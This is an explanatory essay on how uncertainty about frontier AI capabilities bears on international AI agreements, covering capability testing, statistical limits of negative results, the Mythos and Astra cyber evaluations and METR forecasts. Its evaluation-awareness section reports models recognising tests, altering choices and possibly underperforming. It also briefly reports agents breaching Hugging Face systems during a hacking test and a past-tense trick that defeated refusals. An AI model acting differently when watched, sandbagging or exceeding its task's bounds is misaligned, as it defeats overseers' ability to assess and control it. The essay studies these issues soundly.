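# How uncertainty about frontier AI capabilities bears on precautionary international agreements

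## Background: deciding about AI before its capabilities are understood

In a precautionary international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states limit, jointly oversee or at least warn each other about the most advanced AI systems before anyone has established what those systems can do. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments jointly declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of the technology. Supporters and opponents of precautionary agreements often agree that AI is poorly understood, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to act now or to wait.

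### How a frontier model comes by its abilities

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas earlier AI programs usually did one job. The term "frontier" is relative, so a rule written for frontier models covers different models each year. Few organisations can build a frontier model. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of the total.

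A model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which together turn an input into an output. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text, images and other material through the model, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the material a little better. This goes on for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The number of arithmetic operations in the whole run is its training compute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the largest runs at probably more than 10²⁶ operations. (Their report is the second edition of an assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.)

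Developers do not specify a model's abilities during pre-training. They train it to make good predictions, and it develops skills such as translation because they help with prediction. Post-training, the next stage, is more directed. Developers reward the model for correct answers in mathematics or code, test it, and repeat until they are satisfied with the results. They still have to test the model to learn whether it has acquired the skill they intended, and that skill can usually be put to other uses. For example, a model that writes working software can also help to write malware. Inspecting the weights is a poor substitute for testing, because researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output.

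Some of a model's abilities go unnoticed until someone finds the right way to prompt it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so in some sense the models could already do the sums, but earlier testers had no way of knowing this. "Capability" here therefore means what a model can be made to do, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. "Elicitation" is testers' use of prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers call sudden gains like the one in addition "emergent capabilities", and they disagree about how unpredictable such gains are.

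### Three things that may be unknown

Discussions of "uncertainty about AI" often conflate three questions: what an existing model can do, what future models will be able to do, and what harm would follow from those capabilities. A government can be fairly sure of the answer to one question and have little idea of the answer to another.

Developers can remain uncertain about what a model can do even after testing it. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Governments considering a treaty face a similar choice on a larger scale, since they must decide whether to take precautions against capabilities that have not been confirmed.

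Future models pose a different problem because they can't be tested yet. Forecasters can extrapolate the inputs with some confidence. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by 5⁵, or roughly 3,000. Predicting abilities from those inputs is much harder. In a Forecasting Research Institute study cited by Bengio and colleagues, experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was reporting a top FrontierMath score of 88%. The panel's figure covers the first three tiers of the test, so the two numbers may not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts' median estimate of 2030 appears to have been about four years too late.

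Harm is the least settled of the three, because it depends on people and institutions as well as on the model. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This result demonstrates a capability, but Bengio and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether attackers will use that capability to break in faster than defenders use it to patch. The evidence on employment is also mixed. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Better tests of the models would not have predicted this contrast, which the United Nations panel reads as evidence that one technology can have different results under different institutions.

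Knowledge of frontier AI capabilities is also unevenly spread. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts see mainly the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical staff to assess a frontier model. So when states negotiate over AI, a few have close access to the companies that hold the evidence, and the others have to take much of it on trust.

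### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

How to decide sensibly depends on how much is missing, and it helps to keep three conditions apart.

Risk, in the strict sense, means that the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. A fire insurer is the usual example. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and rebuilding one costs $300,000, the expected annual loss is $300 per house. The insurer can set a premium a little above that without knowing which house will burn.

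Deep uncertainty means that people can list the possible outcomes but have no agreed probabilities for them. The state of AI in 2030 is an example. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up four scenarios for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the first, progress stalls and AI in 2030 can do little more than it could in 2025. In the second, progress slows and AI systems become useful assistants. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace and AI systems can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The OECD judged all four plausible and did not rank them.

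A single decision-maker can reasonably put a probability on any outcome, but a treaty has many decision-makers, and their probabilities differ. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction.

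A gap of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose an agreement costs its members 10 units, and its only benefit is to prevent a loss of 100 units if progress does accelerate in this way. At a probability of 20%, the expected benefit is 20 units and the members should sign, but at 8% it is only 8 units, less than the agreement costs. Both groups can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree, and they have no record of past cases to help them decide whose probability to use.

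Ignorance means that some possible outcomes have not been identified. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and nobody thought of the damage they might do to the ozone layer until the 1970s. Minor cases of such ignorance have already occurred in AI. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers found that putting a request into the past tense could get around the refusal. A tester who had not thought of changing the tense would have recorded the safeguard as sound.

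Each of the three questions about models and harm can involve more than one of these conditions. Testers can repeat a fixed test on an existing model and count the failures, so its failure rate on that test is close to a matter of risk. How the same model might fail in uses nobody has imagined is a matter of ignorance.

Public statements about AI do not always make clear which condition the speaker has in mind. When the United Nations (2026) released its panel's report, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That would be true whether the harm were likely or had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so an argument from it to a treaty needs a further premise about how bad the harm would be or who should bear the burden of proof.

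### The evidence dilemma

Both scientific bodies call the policymaker's predicament the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel stresses the risk of waiting. It says governments need evidence to decide well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide, because "the evidence lags behind the pace of AI development". The panel adds that the dilemma is serious but can be overcome, and points to harder tests, better methods for looking inside models and continued monitoring after release.

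The agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, and some other scientists contributed to both. Neither body recommends a policy. The safety report disclaims specific recommendations, and the panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The best AI models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into effect, and a treaty also needs the consent of several governments. Evidence of harm takes longer still, because a system has to be widely used before anyone can measure its effects on people. Companies also withhold some of the existing evidence for commercial or security reasons.

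Acting early has also caused problems. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Training compute was a reasonable guide to capability when the drafters chose it, but developers have since learned to get better results by letting a trained model compute for longer on each question. A threshold based on training compute does not account for that gain.

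The risks of waiting and of acting early both depend on what can be undone. Waiting is dangerous if the harm is severe and hard to reverse, or if it arrives faster than governments can respond. If the harm builds slowly and leaves time for correction, governments lose little by waiting and learn a good deal. Acting early is dangerous if rules are hard to change once made, but much less so if their makers can easily amend or drop them. Experts disagree even about when the harm might come. Contributors to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) ranged from people who thought the gravest dangers were decades away to people who expected severe threats to public safety within a few years.

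### Kinds of agreement

International agreements on AI can range from information sharing to a ban. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Kind of agreement | What states undertake | What they must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | To support a common assessment of what AI can do and what it risks | Who the experts are |
| Incident notification | To warn each other when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | What counts as an incident |
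| Common standards | To test and secure models in comparable ways | Which tests to trust |
| Binding limits | To keep models, or the computing power used to train them, below a stated level | A quantity that inspectors can measure |
| Prohibition | To refrain from building a whole class of systems, such as superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work | A definition of the class, before any member of it exists |

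The amount of knowledge an agreement requires does not rise evenly down the table. States can share science while knowing almost nothing about AI capabilities, and that is when they most need to share it. A graded limit requires fine measurement of capabilities, while a flat ban may require less, although its drafters have to describe something nobody has seen.

Common standards could build on existing work. More than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines for AI are already in use around the world, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a guide from a United Nations information centre. They are inconsistent with one another, and hardly anyone has checked whether they work. Bengio and colleagues list drawbacks of international coordination alongside its benefits: it constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and can involve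 long negotiations among governments with different aims.

A legally binding treaty need not be strict. The Council of Europe (2026), which opens some of its treaties to non-member states, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how capable a model may be. A state that signs it announces an intention to be bound, but is bound only once it has ratified the convention and the convention has entered into force.

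As of December 2026, the shared science consists of the two expert reports. For incident notification, China and the United States have agreed to set up a channel, as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reported in September. Governments have no comparable standards for evaluating models and no binding limits on capability, and prohibition treaties exist only as drafts. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories in October, of which only the European Union had ratified the convention.

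## What capability tests can and cannot show

A limit on what AI models may do depends on tests, and the tests are immature. The United Nations panel calls evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions that could assess models independently "embryonic". It also warns that leading models are getting better at recognising test conditions, so a reassuring result may mislead. Money and practice will fix some of these problems, but they can't remove a logical one. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but if the ability doesn't appear, the test only makes it more likely that the model lacks it.

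### How an evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do a given thing. Testers begin by choosing a threat, deciding who might do what harm with a model's help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that also tests models, compares 12 companies' published policies for managing severe risks. The most common threats in these policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine of the companies also set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

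Testers use proxy tasks that stand in for the threat, because nobody will run the direct test of Anthropic's threshold, which would be to give novices the model and see whether they build a weapon. According to METR, Anthropic tested one of its 2025 models by comparing how novices did with and without its help, by having it automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and by scoring its answers to a public set of biology questions. Hacking is easier to test realistically. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated computer networks and lets models attack them.

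Test results also depend on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out what a model can do. A model may fail because it lacks a tool, gives up early or refuses the request, and these failures are weak evidence of what a determined user could get from it. So testers reword prompts, supply software, allow more time and sometimes train the model further. Seven of the 12 companies in METR's comparison have policies that commit them to eliciting a model's full capabilities. The other five may do so in practice without committing to it.

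A model's score on a capability test can depend heavily on how many attempts the testers allow. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt. If testers allow one attempt per system, it will score about 10%. If they allow 16 independent attempts and count any success, it will score about 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, draws on some tests that allow one attempt and on others from the company OpenAI that allow 12 or 16. The 81% figure is more relevant for an attacker who can retry freely, and the 10% figure for one who will be caught after a single failure.

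The last step is to infer from the scores whether the threat is real. Testers have to infer a general ability from the scores, and then infer from that ability whether harm would occur in the world. They usually rely on expert judgement for both inferences.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model writes a program that breaks into a well-protected browser, and testers confirm that it did the work itself and didn't copy a published answer, there is little doubt that it has the capability. A failed test shows only that the model didn't succeed with the prompts, tools, budget and effort the testers used. Some models, for example, could add large numbers only when prompted to work step by step, so they would have failed tests of that skill before anyone tried such prompts.

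Some invented numbers show how much depends on elicitation. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability at 30%. The test never produces a false success, and a model with the ability would reveal it in 90% of such tests. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability after all falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 4%.

Now weaken the elicitation so that the test brings out the ability only half the time. The same failure leaves a chance of

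(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 18%.

A success would have raised the chance that the model has the ability to 100%, whether the test detects the ability in 90% or 50% of the models that have it. But testers rarely know which rate applies to their own test. To measure it, they would need a supply of models known to have the ability, which doesn't exist for abilities that are only now appearing.

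Real tests also involve small numbers of attempts. The AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network called Cooling Tower. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 out of 10 attempts, and no other model the institute tried ever completed it. At the usual 95% level of confidence, 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the zeros are compatible with anything up to 26%. It is fairly safe to conclude that Mythos Preview was better, but it would be wrong to conclude that the other models couldn't complete the attack.

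### What a hundred failures rule out

Statistics can put a number on part of what a negative result leaves open. Let p be the probability that a model succeeds on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For 100 trials,

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295,

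or about 3%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 100 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. A handy approximation for large n is 3/n.

A widely used model gets many more than 100 tries. Even at a 3% success rate, a million uses of the kind tested would produce about 30,000 successes.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this still allows in a million uses |
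|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. A million uses also would not mean a million attempts at harm. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel, but very few of them are trying to make a weapon. The calculation is most worrying for things that many people attempt, such as fraud or routine hacking, though one success at something rarer may do far more damage.

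The bound also rests on two assumptions that tests often violate. The first is that trials are independent. Testers who run ten tasks ten times each nominally have 100 trials. But if a model either can or can't do a given task, the repetitions add almost no information, and the correct bound is the one for ten trials, 26%.

The other assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose one user in a thousand knows a prompting method that works half the time, and nobody else ever succeeds. A million uses, one per user, would then produce 500 successes. Testers who don't know the method will see none, whether they run 100 trials or 100,000. Even if they drew their 100 trials at random from real use, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no successes. Good elicitation therefore includes a deliberate search for the skilled user's method, because anyone who has found it will see a success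 within a few tries. Ten trials by an expert attacker can be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones, although no formula gives the number of ordinary trials that one expert trial can replace.

### Tests that wear out

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest achievable score that their results no longer show which is better. That highest score is often well below 100%. In ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws, a model gets credit only if it uses a flaw to run code of its own choosing. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws permit this, so Epoch treats 65% as the maximum. A score of 60% is therefore nearly perfect, though it can look mediocre.

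New benchmarks don't stay useful for long. In June 2026, Epoch relied partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript, because the benchmark was new and no model was close to a perfect score. By the start of September, OpenAI's Astra model had scored 100%, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

A perfect score on a public test raises a second worry, which researchers call contamination. The flaws in ExploitBench were already public, so a model's training material might have included descriptions of them, or even working attacks. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than the company's previous model. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, so it could not have memorised how to exploit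 them.

Few outsiders can check a benchmark this closely. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks that autumn. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and couldn't find enough information to reach a verdict on the other four.

### The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

These problems combined in the argument over Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reported the company's tests of the model, described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, for use in securing their own software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores and that its general release had caused no catastrophe.

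Epoch AI's June review collected the public evidence and separated two skills that both sides had tended to treat as one. An attacker needs to find a flaw in software and then exploit it, which means writing the input or program that uses the flaw to break in.

Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Its index of about fifteen benchmarks placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the recent trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics' mistake was understandable, because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score. The gap became clear only when harder tests appeared.

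The evidence on finding flaws is much harder to interpret. No unsaturated public benchmark measured that skill in source code, so Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April, when Mythos Preview arrived, and 262% above it in May. This rise may not reflect a leap in capability, because the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are. The May count was 3.6 times the 2025 average, and 3.6 times as much searching with a model no better than earlier ones could have produced it. Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search.

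Epoch's best evidence against a large leap comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that older models were already very good at this work. That is reasonable, but this failure to find more is ambiguous too, because we would also expect it if curl still had deep flaws that neither the old models nor the new one could find.

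Overall, Epoch thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter. This could still have a large practical effect, because human experts have to check everything an AI reports.

It is also unclear whether these capabilities would translate into successful attacks. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, but the simulated networks were vulnerable. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Two months of unusually close attention to one model and one type of threat therefore produced a confident answer about exploiting flaws, a tentative answer about finding them and no answer about attacks on the targets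 that matter most to governments.

### Equal scores, unequal work

A benchmark can also be sound and fresh and still measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On these tasks, however, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

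None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so using models as graders to save money could be unreliable.

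The previous round of the same exercise makes the index look even less informative. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two companies' earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both averaged 65%. If the grading was equally strict in both rounds, Anthropic's new model was much better at this work than its predecessor, while OpenAI's was no better. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers want to separate new models from old ones, so they don't necessarily calibrate the tasks against people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model specifically for the test.

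Averaging also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall index score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. An agreement that set a limit of 165 on the overall score would therefore have covered GPT-6 Astra but not Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering.

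Tests of real work are limited by their small size. Epoch's set had 11 tasks in October, so a swing of 50 points on one task would move a model's average by 4.5 points. The choice of tasks also matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it also found the model poor at software engineering. There is probably no fact about which of the two models is more capable in general. This may not matter much for an agreement about AI, since the drafters are likely to care about particular dangerous abilities, but it means a general score is a weak guide to any one of those abilities.

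### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It matters most for tests of how a model behaves when it has a choice, such as whether it follows safety instructions. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it otherwise would, so testers may learn little about how it behaves outside tests.

The best recent figures on evaluation awareness come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with looser restrictions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how they were produced. Anthropic ran the model through many artificial situations. An investigator then examined each transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally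 treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models.

Reading a model's internal states improves on the older method of counting how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. Such counts are hard to interpret. The online notes *Evaluation Awareness* report that Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than its predecessor. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and saw no large change in how the model reasoned about being in a test.

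An audit can provide weaker evidence about a model's behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves in an audit of 100 situations. If every situation counts, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 3%. But if recognising the test shaped its choices in 43 of them, and those 43 therefore provide no evidence about its behaviour outside tests, only 57 informative trials remain and the bound rises to about 5%.

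Testers could make up for this effect by running more trials, but there is probably a second effect that more trials of the same kind wouldn't fix. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, clear cases of awareness appeared mainly in certain kinds of situation, including the most extreme scenarios. If that holds for newer models, the trials that remain informative are disproportionately mild, and auditors know least about the model's behaviour where the stakes are highest.

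The 43% does not measure how often the model behaved better than it otherwise would have. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. A more useful measure would be what cheema calls evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model that always recognised tests but never changed its behaviour would pose no problem for auditors.

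A model's awareness that it is being tested could raise or lower its score on a capability test. It might attack a practice network more readily than it would attack a real company, or it might perform below its best. This makes negative results unreliable but not positive ones, because a working exploit proves ability whatever the model believed when it wrote it.

Doubts about testing have already changed one company's official view of its models. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (conduct its developers do not intend) from "very low" to "low". In a risk report that August, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent reports of incidents during hacking evaluations. OpenAI has described an incident of this type, in which agents running the ExploitGym test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face,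 which the test was not designed to measure.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Anthropic was one of the developers that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out a danger. It did so in May with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached the weapons threshold or, as Anthropic explained, if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some of the outside experts who tested it reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Neither finding showed that a novice could make a weapon with its help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined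 whether the model needed the stronger safeguards, but could not rule out that it did.

The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model's weights, and software that monitors conversations and blocks help with biological weapons. Anthropic accepted that the software would block some harmless requests by mistake. It also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

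OpenAI faced a similar decision about hacking in 2026. Under its policy, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then still in development, was at this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and the opinions of experts. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments for the model, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would also test it.

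On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the definition. Experts had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a single file let the model's commands run on the underlying computer.

The uncertainty about Astra lasted 25 days. Opus 4's status was harder to settle, and the difference has more to do with the threats than with the companies. Testers can let a model build a real exploit on an isolated machine, so they can confirm a suspected hacking capability within weeks. They cannot let a model help a novice build a real biological weapon, so they have to rely on proxies, and a gap between the proxies and the threat will remain however long they test. Anthropic also observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer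 to a threshold. A precaution that lasts until a model's status is known may therefore end soon when the concern is hacking but continue indefinitely when it is biological weapons.

"Cannot rule out" also has no fixed meaning. No finite number of tests can rule anything out completely, so the phrase must mean that the remaining chance is too large to ignore. Companies don't usually say how large that chance is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's latest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by intuition, without stating what score would have triggered the next biology threshold.

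The results in that case are mixed. In an exercise with a virus that infects bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Yet no plan from any such exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold, but doubts that this method would give warning before a model crosses it.

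The rule a company adopts affects its incentive to test thoroughly. If it must add safeguards only after someone has proved the danger, a weak test saves it money, because weak tests rarely prove anything. A company that must keep safeguards until tests have cleared the model has a reason to find out more, but also a reason to declare the model cleared too early, so it matters who decides what counts as clearance. So far the companies have written their own definitions and judged their own results. States that based an agreement on these judgements would be relying on them for the hardest cases, which are models close to the threshold for clearance.

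### What testing establishes well

Tests work best when they produce the dangerous behavior itself in safe conditions. Astra's attack on the browser settled whether an AI could carry out such an attack, regardless of any doubts about saturation, contamination or evaluation awareness. Such a result gives a minimum estimate of what the model can do, which better elicitation can only raise.

Comparisons between models are fairly reliable too, if the testers treat both models alike and neither is near the maximum score. OpenAI used the same set of tricks to try to get Astra and its predecessor to help with forbidden hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and the older model refused 59%. Real attackers may try different tricks, so their success rate against Astra may not be 8.5%, but the difference between the models is still good evidence that the safeguards improved.

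Negative test results are most reliable when a model is far from being dangerous. If it can't do the simple parts of a dangerous task, better prompting would have to improve its performance a great deal to make it a threat, so testers can clear it with some confidence. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most AI models are probably this far from being dangerous, so a government could exempt them from a strict agreement with little risk and concentrate its testers on the few that are hard to judge.

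Comparisons can also show how far the rest of the field is behind the leaders. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, scores about as well on hacking tests as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. That estimate doesn't depend on knowing what either model could do to a real power grid. It is still useful to negotiators because an agreement among a handful of companies and governments can't keep an ability out of circulation once it is in a model that anyone can download.

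## What forecasts of AI progress can and cannot support

A treaty signed years from now would apply to models that do not yet exist and cannot be tested, so negotiators depend on forecasts. Forecasters extend a measured trend, ask experts for probabilities, or write scenarios. Each of these methods has produced notable errors since 2022.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how it gets the number. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. If t is the human time and h is the model's horizon,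 the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its horizon for 80% success was only 25 minutes, as the online commentator tdko noted at the time. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8 and a success rate of about 26% on tasks that take a person eight hours.

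A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks, and its results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the work, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours.

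Horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the current doubling time at 3.6 months.

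The error bars have also grown. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, notes that the test set had just 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. When a model succeeds at most of the hardest tasks, there is little data to fix the upper end of the curve. In May METR warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. Many of the human times for long tasks were also estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, people had been timed on only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

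### Is the trend sturdier than its points?

The growth rate seems easier to measure than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error multiplies every model's horizon by a similar amount, so it largely cancels out of the growth rate.

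Results on a different set of tasks give the same impression. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. It estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

The rate has not been constant, though. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Forecasters have to use their own judgment about which period to extrapolate from, because the data don't determine it.

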